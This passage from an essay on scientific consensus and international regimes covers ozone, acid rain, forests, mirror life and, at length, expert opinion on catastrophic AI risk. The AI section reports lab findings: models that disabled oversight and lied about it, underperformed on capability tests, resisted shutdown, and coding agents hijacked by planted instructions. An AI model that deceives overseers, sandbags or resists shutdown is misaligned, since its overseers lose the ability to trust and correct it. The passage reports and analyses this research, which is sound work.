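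The United States is also opening the seabed in its own waters. On 19 November 2026 it held its first auction of seabed mineral leases, off American Samoa, and one company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026). That is about 19 cents an acre, which suggests the expected profits are still speculative. A judge had already thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale, according to The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026). Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US Law* (2026) reports that the court found regulators had broken the Endangered Species Act by failing to assess the risks to endangered marine life.

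### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists are also asking governments to prevent the hazard of mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural life uses almost only left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them, and that most antibiotics would not work against them. They could then infect people, animals and plants and spread like an invasive species.

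In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is a strong form of precaution because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. The scientists did not object to individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

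Nobody can directly test the full danger of mirror bacteria without creating them. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that they could be created in 10 to 30 years. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe agree that nobody should make them, including several who once hoped to do so. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently reviewed the analysis and supported its main findings. The researchers who gave up their own project pass Haas's test for an epistemic community, because they changed their policy advice when their beliefs about the danger changed. They were not giving up much money, however. Two American grants in 2019 for work towards mirror cells totalled almost $4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

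International bodies have so far offered advice. A June 2025 conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to set "red lines" before the technology is ready.

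The United States has gone further at home. A policy of 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for dangerous research that makes biological agents more harmful, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category (United States Government, 2026). According to another footnote, stopping such research nationwide would require new legislation. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules. Britain's main research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

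Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments cannot wait and adjust, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They advise the United States to work with China first, start on treaties and legislation at the same time, and promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A government might still try to build mirror life if it rejected the warnings or thought it could control the organism as a weapon.

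Countries could more easily agree to ban the finished mirror organism than the steps towards it, since almost nobody now wants the organism and its harm could reach every country. Some scientists want a ban to include mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins. But mirror ribosomes could also make mirror proteins for medicine, so a ban would deprive researchers and drug companies of something they may want.

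## Whether consensus produces regimes or regimes produce consensus

The 2018 agreement on the central Arctic Ocean set up a joint research programme before anyone had assessed the fish stocks there. If scientists one day agree on how much fishing the area can support, the treaty will have helped produce that consensus. In the ozone case, by contrast, chemists had worked out the basic hazard years before governments negotiated.

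Expert agreement and treaties often occur together. Expert agreement may lead governments to adopt a treaty, a treaty may fund the research that leads experts to agree, or something else, such as a problem that is easy to solve, may produce both.

### Dimitrov's comparison of regimes and non-regimes

The objection that researchers mostly study successes applies to regime research in general. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007), in *International Nonregimes*, point out that the field has no control group, and that epistemic communities also worked on protecting coral reefs, but no treaty followed.

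A failure to agree on a treaty is informative only if a treaty was possible. Dimitrov and his colleagues therefore include an issue if at least three countries already have national policies on it, if states could all gain from cooperating, and if something else favours a treaty, such as public pressure or the support of the leading power. They include deforestation but exclude street litter on these criteria.

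The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov had already made such a comparison in *Science and International Environmental Policy* (2005), which covers two problems that have treaties and two that do not. He distinguished between what experts knew about a problem's extent, its causes, and its consequences, especially those in other countries.

| Problem | Extent | Causes | Harm across borders | Result |
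|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss, 1987 | No global loss measured | Chemistry agreed, Antarctic hole disputed | Agreed: less ozone lets in more ultraviolet light | Binding limits |
| Acid rain, 1979 | Fish losses recorded, amounts uncertain | Sulphur from burning fuel | Agreed that sulphur travels between countries | Framework convention, then binding cuts |
| Deforestation | Well measured | Logging, farming, roads and dams | Unclear | Talks without a treaty |
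| Coral reef damage | Patchy data | Pollution, building, fishing and warming, in uncertain shares | Unclear | No formal talks |

Dimitrov found that knowledge of harm across borders mattered most to whether a regime formed, and knowledge of a problem's extent mattered much less. In a treaty, governments exchange promises, and a government has little reason to do so unless the other country's conduct affects it. Brazil and others argued that trees were a national resource, and even diplomats from Canada, which wanted a forest treaty, accepted that each country could protect its forests effectively by acting alone.

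The forest talks faced other obstacles. The United States and Brazil led the opposition to a treaty, logging and farming interests were strong, and countries with the most forest would have carried the heaviest duties. After eight rounds of talks between 1995 and 2000, governments created the UN Forum on Forests without giving it power to make policy. Dimitrov, who attended its sessions, saw both sides weaken it. Opponents wanted a harmless forum they could call a success, while supporters wanted a useless one that would prove the need for a treaty.

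Coral reefs are a better test because these obstacles were missing. No industry lobbied against protection, and tourism and drug companies stood to gain from it. The United States, Japan, France and Australia supported an initiative that eventually involved some 80 governments, but its members preferred to keep it informal. Global reports relied heavily on anecdotes and expert opinion and left out the consequences of reef damage.

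The interest-based model offers another explanation for the missing reef treaty, which is that damage to reefs may stay mostly local. If so, the physical facts explain why there is no treaty, and knowledge adds nothing. Acid rain helps to separate the effect of knowledge from that of the physical facts, because OECD delegates began to take it seriously once they accepted that sulphur might travel across borders, although the winds had not changed.

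Desertification, the degradation of land in dry regions, fits Dimitrov's account poorly. Most of the harm is local, and in the early 1990s scientists disagreed about how far deserts were spreading and how much of this was due to drought. On his account, states should have failed to agree on a treaty, as they did with forests, but they adopted a convention in 1994.

African governments pressed for the desertification convention at the 1992 Rio summit, partly in the hope of aid. The convention asks affected countries to draw up action programmes and richer countries to support them, but it sets no limits on land use. Dimitrov's finding may therefore apply only to treaties that restrict what states do at home. The Mediterranean protocol on land-based pollution fits this narrower claim, because governments signed it without knowing how far pollution travelled but did not set emission limits.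 Researchers would have to test the claim on new cases, because it was fitted to these ones.

### What the large comparisons found

In *Polar politics*, Young and Osherenko (1993) brought together studies of five Arctic issues and tested the same hypotheses about power, interests, knowledge and context on each. States made agreements on North Pacific fur seals, the Svalbard archipelago, polar bears and the ozone layer. They held no formal talks on Arctic haze, winter pollution that drifts north from industrial regions.

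Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, drew on this work and other case studies. They found little support for the theory that regimes need a dominant state to create them, and noted that individual leaders were important at turning points in virtually every successful case. States also reached agreement by several different routes. They concluded that the theory of epistemic communities needed much more development before anyone could test it properly.

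Events unrelated to an issue can also change the regime that results. The First World War stopped the Svalbard talks for six years, and the regime of 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914.

Two later projects coded case studies as numerical data. Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and their colleagues published the results of the Oslo-Seattle project in 2002, and Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published the first results from the International Regimes Database in 2006. Both projects split regimes into components and periods to get more cases. Breitmeier, Underdal and Young then ran similar tests on both datasets in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011).

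| | Oslo-Seattle project | International Regimes Database |
|---|---|---|
| Regimes | 14 | 23 |
| Cases | 44, of which 37 were usable | 92 components, giving 172 sets of scores |
| Who gave the scores | The project's own researchers | Experts on each regime, usually two per component |
| Outcome compared | Change in states' behaviour | Compliance with the rules |
| Link between poor understanding of the problem and that outcome | −0.36 | −0.30 |
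| Link between the regime's contribution to knowledge and that outcome | +0.59 | +0.28 |
| Average score for improving knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Average score for solving the problem (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.63 |

The links are average partial correlations, which run from −1 to +1 and measure how closely two things go together with other factors held constant. One of those factors was how sharply states' interests conflicted. Regimes still did better on problems that experts understood well, so weaker conflicts of interest cannot fully explain the result.

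In the Oslo-Seattle data, a conflict of interests did little harm on its own but a great deal when experts also understood the problem poorly. When the regime was capable, the problem was well understood and there was little conflict, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. When all three conditions were reversed, the odds were 1 to 8, or about 11%. These figures do not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the other two conditions change as well.

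Breitmeier and colleagues also looked for combinations of conditions that regularly accompanied success. Good understanding of the problem was part of all but one of the successful combinations in the Oslo-Seattle data, and all of those in the larger database. Understanding seems close to necessary for a regime to work, but it is not enough, because regimes also failed on problems that experts understood well.

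These studies provide much less evidence about how regimes form. The databases contain only regimes that exist, so they cannot show whether good understanding made a treaty more likely. Underdal and Young were also re-examining data from projects they had helped to lead, and many of the experts who gave the scores probably knew how each regime had turned out.

The order of events is also unclear. Regimes that did more to improve knowledge changed behaviour more, perhaps because research persuaded states, or because committed states paid for more research. Judging by the scores, regimes seem better at improving knowledge than at solving problems, as one would expect if they produce part of the consensus.

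### Bodies that governments created and funded

The governments that negotiated the treaties on fallout, European air pollution and climate set up the main expert bodies on these subjects before signing them. The UN radiation committee dates from 1955, eight years before the test ban. The European monitoring network, EMEP, began two years before the 1979 convention, which then kept it going. The IPCC began four years before the climate convention.

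Funding an expert body does not guarantee agreement. The radiation committee, for example, never settled the question of low-dose effects. EMEP did more to create a consensus, because before it existed nobody could say in any detail which country's sulphur fell where.

Scientists would probably have detected warming without the IPCC, though governments might have found the results easier to dismiss. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala, 1998) describes how American officials disagreed about the science and settled on a panel whose members governments would nominate. Some of them distrusted the small independent group that had been advising UN agencies. How experts reached agreement was therefore partly a political choice.

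Scholars sometimes call such bodies epistemic institutions, organisations that gather, judge and certify knowledge for governments. Studies of them focus more on their rules, such as who nominates authors and who approves the final text, than on what experts believe. In *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the conclusion to Haas's collection, he and Emanuel Adler wrote that experts' influence lasts mainly through the institutions they help to create. A group of experts may persuade a few officials to set up a body, which then trains and funds people who share the founders' views. Agreement among its members thirty years later is then weaker evidence of independent judgement than agreement among the founders.

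Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, goes further in *States of Knowledge* (2004), arguing that societies develop their knowledge of the world and their political arrangements together, so that neither comes first. She calls this co-production. In the same book, Clark Miller uses the IPCC as an example. Scientists had long treated climate as the average weather of a place. Once they, and the bodies that governments created for them, described it as a single global system, it became a matter for global institutions, which then supported more research on that system. Critical loads for acid rain also fit Jasanoff's argument, since scientists mapped them for negotiators and the maps then affected each country's emission cuts.

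Jasanoff's argument also complicates Dimitrov's finding. Experts did not know how reef damage affected other countries, partly because the monitoring programme was not designed to measure this. France slowed the studies most likely to show that pollution crossed the Mediterranean. When governments do not want a treaty, their reluctance may be a cause of ignorance about cross-border harm as well as a result of it.

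Co-production is hard to disprove. If science and politics always shape each other, any sequence of events fits the theory. The theory becomes testable only when a researcher specifies which influence should have come first in a given case and looks for evidence that can be dated.

### Using dates to separate cause and effect

One way to tell whether consensus or the regime came first is to record what experts agreed on before talks opened, at signature and five years later. Where talks failed, the date they failed can replace the date of signature.

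| Case | Before talks | Signature or failure | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 1958: fallout probably causes genetic harm, amount disputed | 1963: much the same | 1968: effect of low doses still disputed |
| Acid rain convention | 1977: sulphur crosses borders, harm to fish disputed | 1979: much the same | 1984: harm to fish better established, harm to forests disputed |
| Montreal Protocol | 1982: chlorine destroys ozone, size of future loss uncertain | 1987: loss expected if emissions grow, cause of the Antarctic hole disputed | 1992: losses measured and human-made chlorine blamed |
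| Climate convention | 1990: emissions will cause warming, not yet clearly detected | 1992: much the same | 1997: "discernible" human influence |
| Forests | About 1990: forests shrinking, harm abroad unclear | 1992: no treaty at Rio | 1997: rate of loss better measured, harm abroad still unclear |

If consensus caused the treaty, it should have existed before the talks, and governments should have changed position after learning of it. If the treaty produced the consensus, the consensus should have come later and depended on work funded under the treaty.

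In all four cases that ended in a treaty, experts agreed on part of the hazard before the talks, which counts against the idea that regimes alone produce consensus. In three of them, agreement grew after the treaty was signed, so the later consensus cannot have caused the treaty. It did not grow after the test ban, whose signatories had little reason to pay for better estimates of low doses once they had moved their tests underground.

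Growth in knowledge after a treaty is signed does not prove that the treaty was responsible. Knowledge of forest loss also improved, without a treaty. The most important ozone findings of 1987 and 1988 came from research that NASA led and would probably have done anyway. A researcher therefore has to trace the funding and ask which measurements nobody would have made without the treaty. The clearest examples are those from EMEP's stations and the Mediterranean laboratories.

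Levy and colleagues recommend process tracing, the reconstruction of each step of a decision from records and interviews. Ideally, one researcher would date the experts' position from publications and another would date each government's position from its files, and neither would know how the talks ended. The tracing should start early because, as Dunlop warns, experts may adjust their position to gain access to officials before they announce a consensus. Agreement that seems to come before politics may then already reflect what ministers were willing to hear.

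The design also needs more cases in which no treaty was concluded, because one forest case cannot show what usually happens without a treaty. Dates alone would not rule out a common cause either. The easing of tensions between East and West encouraged both joint monitoring of air pollution and the 1979 convention, so monitoring could have come first without causing the treaty.

### How far consensus is a cause

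The evidence best supports the view that scientific consensus helps regimes form. Governments have rarely restricted their own industries without some agreement that harm was crossing borders. But such agreement did not produce a strong climate treaty, and in 1979 it produced only a vague convention on acid rain. The case that consensus is a direct cause is strongest where an existing regime became stricter, as the ozone rules did after 1988. By then, states had already agreed on procedures and companies were developing substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

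Regimes most clearly produce consensus on details, such as how much of one country's sulphur falls on another or how much acid a lake can take. Negotiators need these figures to divide up emission cuts, and few scientists would otherwise have had the money or reason to work them out for a whole continent. The basic warning usually came earlier, from researchers such as Odén, Molina and Rowland, who were not working for a treaty body.

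## What experts agree and disagree about on catastrophic risk from AI

As with ozone and acid rain, researchers warned about AI long before governments set up bodies to assess the danger. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all suggested that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Governments first commissioned a shared assessment in 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and the UN General Assembly created a standing panel two years later. By then at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

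Experts who seem to disagree about "AI risk" are often answering different questions. It helps to separate five claims.

| Claim | Agreement at the end of 2026 | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| People can already misuse AI to cause serious harm | Broad on cyberattacks, partial on biological weapons | How much AI raises the chance of an attack that kills many people |
| People could lose control of future AI | Most think researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, but many doubt this one | Whether AI will have the abilities and tendencies required |
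| Such a catastrophe is likely | None | Estimates run from below 1% to almost 100% |
| It could happen soon | Little | Whether AI that can do most jobs is years or many decades away |
| Known methods would prevent it | Broad agreement that current methods are inadequate | What would be adequate, and whether developers should slow down until they have it |

### The two official assessments

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full control of the text, used evidence published before December 2025 and recommended no policies.

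The UN panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Their first findings appeared on 1 July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which they describe as a "broad consensus", meaning that none of them has to endorse every point. Governments approve the wording of the IPCC's summaries, but they did not approve the wording of this report. Officials therefore could not weaken the findings, but no government has accepted them either. The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so its findings leave out one possible route to catastrophe.

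The two assessments are not independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the earlier assessment, and the panel cites it repeatedly. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

Both assessments describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt rules that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Evidence on asbestos came late because the diseases took decades to appear, whereas AI changes faster than researchers can study it. The United Nations panel adds that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share.

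The UN's leaders presented the findings more confidently than the panel did. Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, "The science is here" (UN News, 2026). In a statement published by the United Nations (2026), Bengio made the narrower claim that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This does not mean that the harm is likely, and neither assessment settles on a probability.

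### Misuse

Experts agree most about cyberattacks, because the attacks are already happening. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states use AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to the United Nations panel, the best models in 2026 could reproduce 83.1% of known software flaws in a standard test, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Experts still disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more, since the same abilities help both.

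The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. But a novice would also need equipment, controlled materials and laboratory skill, and some experts think these remain serious obstacles.

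Researchers try to measure how much AI helps attackers with uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found a substantial effect. Because testing people on real weapons could break the law, researchers give them similar but harmless tasks. Experts therefore don't know how much AI adds to the danger, although they know how it could help an attacker. Scientists in 1963 similarly knew that fallout reached everyone but not how many people it would harm.

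### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They identify three conditions for it. AI would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them in that way, and access to systems where it could do so. An expert's estimate of the overall risk can be treated as a product:

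chance of losing control = chance of the abilities × chance of the tendency, given the abilities × chance that people give it access and fail to stop it, given both

The figures below are invented to show how moderate differences at each step multiply.

| Step | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| AI gains the abilities | 90% | 50% |
| It then tends to act against people's intentions | 60% | 10% |
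| People then give it access and fail to stop it | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of losing control | 27% | 0.5% |

Expert A's estimate is 54 times Expert B's, although neither thinks any step is impossible. Real estimates differ even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives figures for several well-known researchers, taken from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. These are personal guesses, and no measurement can yet show which is closest.

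Evidence on the first condition is growing. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed, because agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. The length of software tasks that agents can complete has grown since then, and one study cited by the United Nations panel found that it doubles every four to seven months.

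The evidence on models' tendencies comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false answers about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. However, the models in these experiments usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

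The United Nations panel was firmest about remedies, writing that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Bengio and colleagues likewise call alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, an open scientific problem. They describe partial methods, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or using one AI system to check another. Experts largely agree that nobody has a proven remedy, but they disagree about whether ordinary engineering will produce one in time.

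### What the surveys measured

Surveys give very different impressions of expert opinion. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) surveyed the people due to attend, 59 of whom allowed their answers to be published.

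The fourth survey, by Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London, reached over 4,000 AI researchers. *Nature* reported on it in April 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment? | Median 5% |
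| Field, 2025 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Field, 2025 | Do people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI? | 43% agreed |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| University College London, 2026 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

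The 3% figure shows what researchers worry about most, not how likely they think extinction is, so it does not measure the same thing as the 5%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. No single worry dominated the London survey, in which 11% named malicious use, 10% general misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% job losses. Some of those who named malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes.

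Small changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asked another group of its respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median rose to 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Thomas Dietterich, an American computer scientist, objected that many of the survey's questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. In some, respondents had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept. He thought a careful analysis of particular risks would be more useful than asking how much to worry. Dietterich was a senior adviser on Bengio's 2026 assessment, so he is not hostile to the subject.

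The choice of respondents matters at least as much. Most of the 59 safety leaders had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was serious, and one critic estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. Some respondents also gave high figures because of the risk of disempowerment, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%.

Field's respondents may also have been self-selected, since only about one in ten people replied. But unlike the others, the survey shows that the two views overlap. Because 77% agreed with one statement and 43% with the other, at least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate those risks.

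Field found that respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who knew less about safety research were more likely to see it as a tool. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism about catastrophic risk.

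The evidence that learning about AI's dangers makes people worry more is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and their views barely changed.

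Answers about timing vary as much as answers about probability. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For a similar question about automating every occupation, the median date was 2116. The safety leaders' median was 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs. These forecasts also become outdated quickly. Field found that 42% of respondents thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about. But according to the United Nations panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, has since risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

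### New cyber abilities and the lack of outside checks

In April 2026 AI developers and large technology and financial companies began using new models to look for weaknesses in widely used software. The United Nations panel reports that within weeks the models had found, on their own, many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The best known of these models was Mythos, from the American company Anthropic. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of such models, it fixed 423. Developers gave only selected organisations access to the models because attackers could also use them to find flaws.

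These results are mainly evidence about the first condition for losing control, because an AI system would probably need hacking skills to stop people from regaining it. They provide no evidence about the second, since the models were doing what people had asked. The United Nations panel reports that attackers got popular coding agents to carry out harmful commands up to 84% of the time by planting instructions in documents and code. An agent with access to important systems could therefore do serious harm without any goal of its own.

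Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. The United Nations panel also found that nobody can reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions. A company could therefore sincerely report that its models pose little risk and be wrong.

Three of the four surveys came before April, and *Nature* reported on the fourth that month, so they are little help in judging how much these findings changed expert opinion. The findings also give no basis for choosing between a 1% and a 50% chance of catastrophe.

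### The sceptics' case

Sceptics make several independent arguments. One is that current methods will not produce AI capable of escaping human control. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. Some objected to forecasts that extend past trends, since trends often level off. This is a reasonable ground for doubting any particular date, but rapid progress since the survey has weakened the argument that such AI is too distant to matter.

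A second argument is that AI is a tool with no desires, so people can turn it off and it has no reason to resist. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and 35% that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. But an agent does not need desires to resist people, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing a task a user gave it. The United Nations panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Sceptics can fairly reply that researchers designed those situations to provoke such behaviour.

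Other sceptics accept that AI might misbehave but expect monitoring to catch it, as it often has so far. The best evidence against relying on monitoring is that models are getting better at recognising tests. LeCun goes further than most sceptics. According to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* instead argues that planning for distant scenarios is impractical because unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone looks. It accepts that people could cause mass death by misusing AI, but treats extinction by a rogue superintelligence as hypothetical. The difficulty of forecasting is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities but a weaker reason for reassurance, since someone who cannot forecast AI also cannot know that the risk is small.

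The last argument is about who benefits from the warnings. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, while other harms get less attention. The London survey gives some support to the worry about attention, since most researchers named other problems first. But a warning can be true even if companies profit from it, and some of the best-known warnings come from academics such as Bengio.

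Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* takes a position between the two camps. It recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent harms but learn about the existential threat as AI becomes more general. The two aims conflict less over some remedies, such as independent testing, which could reveal whether a model is biased or dangerous.

### Whether AI safety researchers are an epistemic community

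AI safety researchers only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community, with its shared values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and policy aim.

| Element | What most safety researchers share | Where they divide |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Preventing an AI catastrophe is urgent | Whether AI seizing power or people using AI to seize it deserves more effort |
| Causal beliefs | Capable AI with the wrong goals could escape control | How well alignment is going |
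| Standards of evidence | Experiments on models are useful | How far to trust reasoning about systems that do not yet exist |
| Policy aim | Voluntary company commitments need independent oversight | Whether to pause development or keep building with better safeguards |

The divisions over evidence and policy are the most serious. The atmospheric chemists who warned about CFCs could measure how fast chlorine destroyed ozone, although they disagreed about the size of the loss. AI safety researchers have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to being uncontrollable, or to determine when the danger would justify stopping. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February, 73% wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to take power, while opinion leaned slightly against more effort on preventing AI from taking power by itself. The arms controllers Adler studied were also divided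 and still influenced a treaty, but their government had adopted one theory as the basis for negotiations.

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they assess. This gives them access to the most capable models, which few outsiders can examine closely, and a chance to influence decisions before release. Haas's experts gained influence through posts in ministries and international bodies, whereas these researchers often work in the industry that governments may regulate. The closest earlier case is leaded petrol, where General Motors and Ethyl paid for almost all the research for 40 years. AI safety research is more open, since universities, public institutes and independent evaluators also test models, though often only with the access that companies allow.

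Haas's test was whether experts would change their advice if their causal beliefs were undermined. For researchers employed by AI companies, the test is harder when their fears grow stronger. If the evidence showed that building more capable models was too dangerous, following it would mean advising their employers to stop.

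## Routes to international AI agreements without expert consensus

Experts do not agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and may not for years. States signed the test ban and the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled comparable questions, so this disagreement does not rule out an agreement on AI, but it does limit what kind governments can reach. In 2026 they discussed AI at the United Nations and at three summits between the American and Chinese presidents, but they accepted almost no obligations.

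### What governments did in 2026

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, in the resolution that also set up the scientific panel. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, the month the panel published its preliminary report. It lets governments compare experience and look for common ground, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

The United States and China negotiated separately. They had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American officials had treated the earlier talks as a way to manage security risks, while China seemed to see them as part of stabilizing the whole relationship. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks.

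After their Washington summit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use it, but China's State Council wrote "AI".

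Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

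| Status | Commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | Nothing on AI that either government has published | |
| Announced by both governments | The AI dialogue and the incident channel | Statements of 25–26 September |
| Announced, to be signed later | A memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, not specific to AI | China's Foreign Ministry |
| Reported by American officials | Human involvement in military decisions, "minimum guardrails" and an exchange of testing methods | Interviews and a speech in November |

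Xi has said publicly that AI should always be under human control, which fits Bessent's account but is much less specific. The only joint text that all three leaders issued in Shenzhen, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

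In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against regulation, but reports of his words differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation. Only the first version would rule out strict national laws as well as international ones. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been clearer in September, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

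### Six routes

Governments could still reach several kinds of agreement, which differ in how much they have to settle beforehand.

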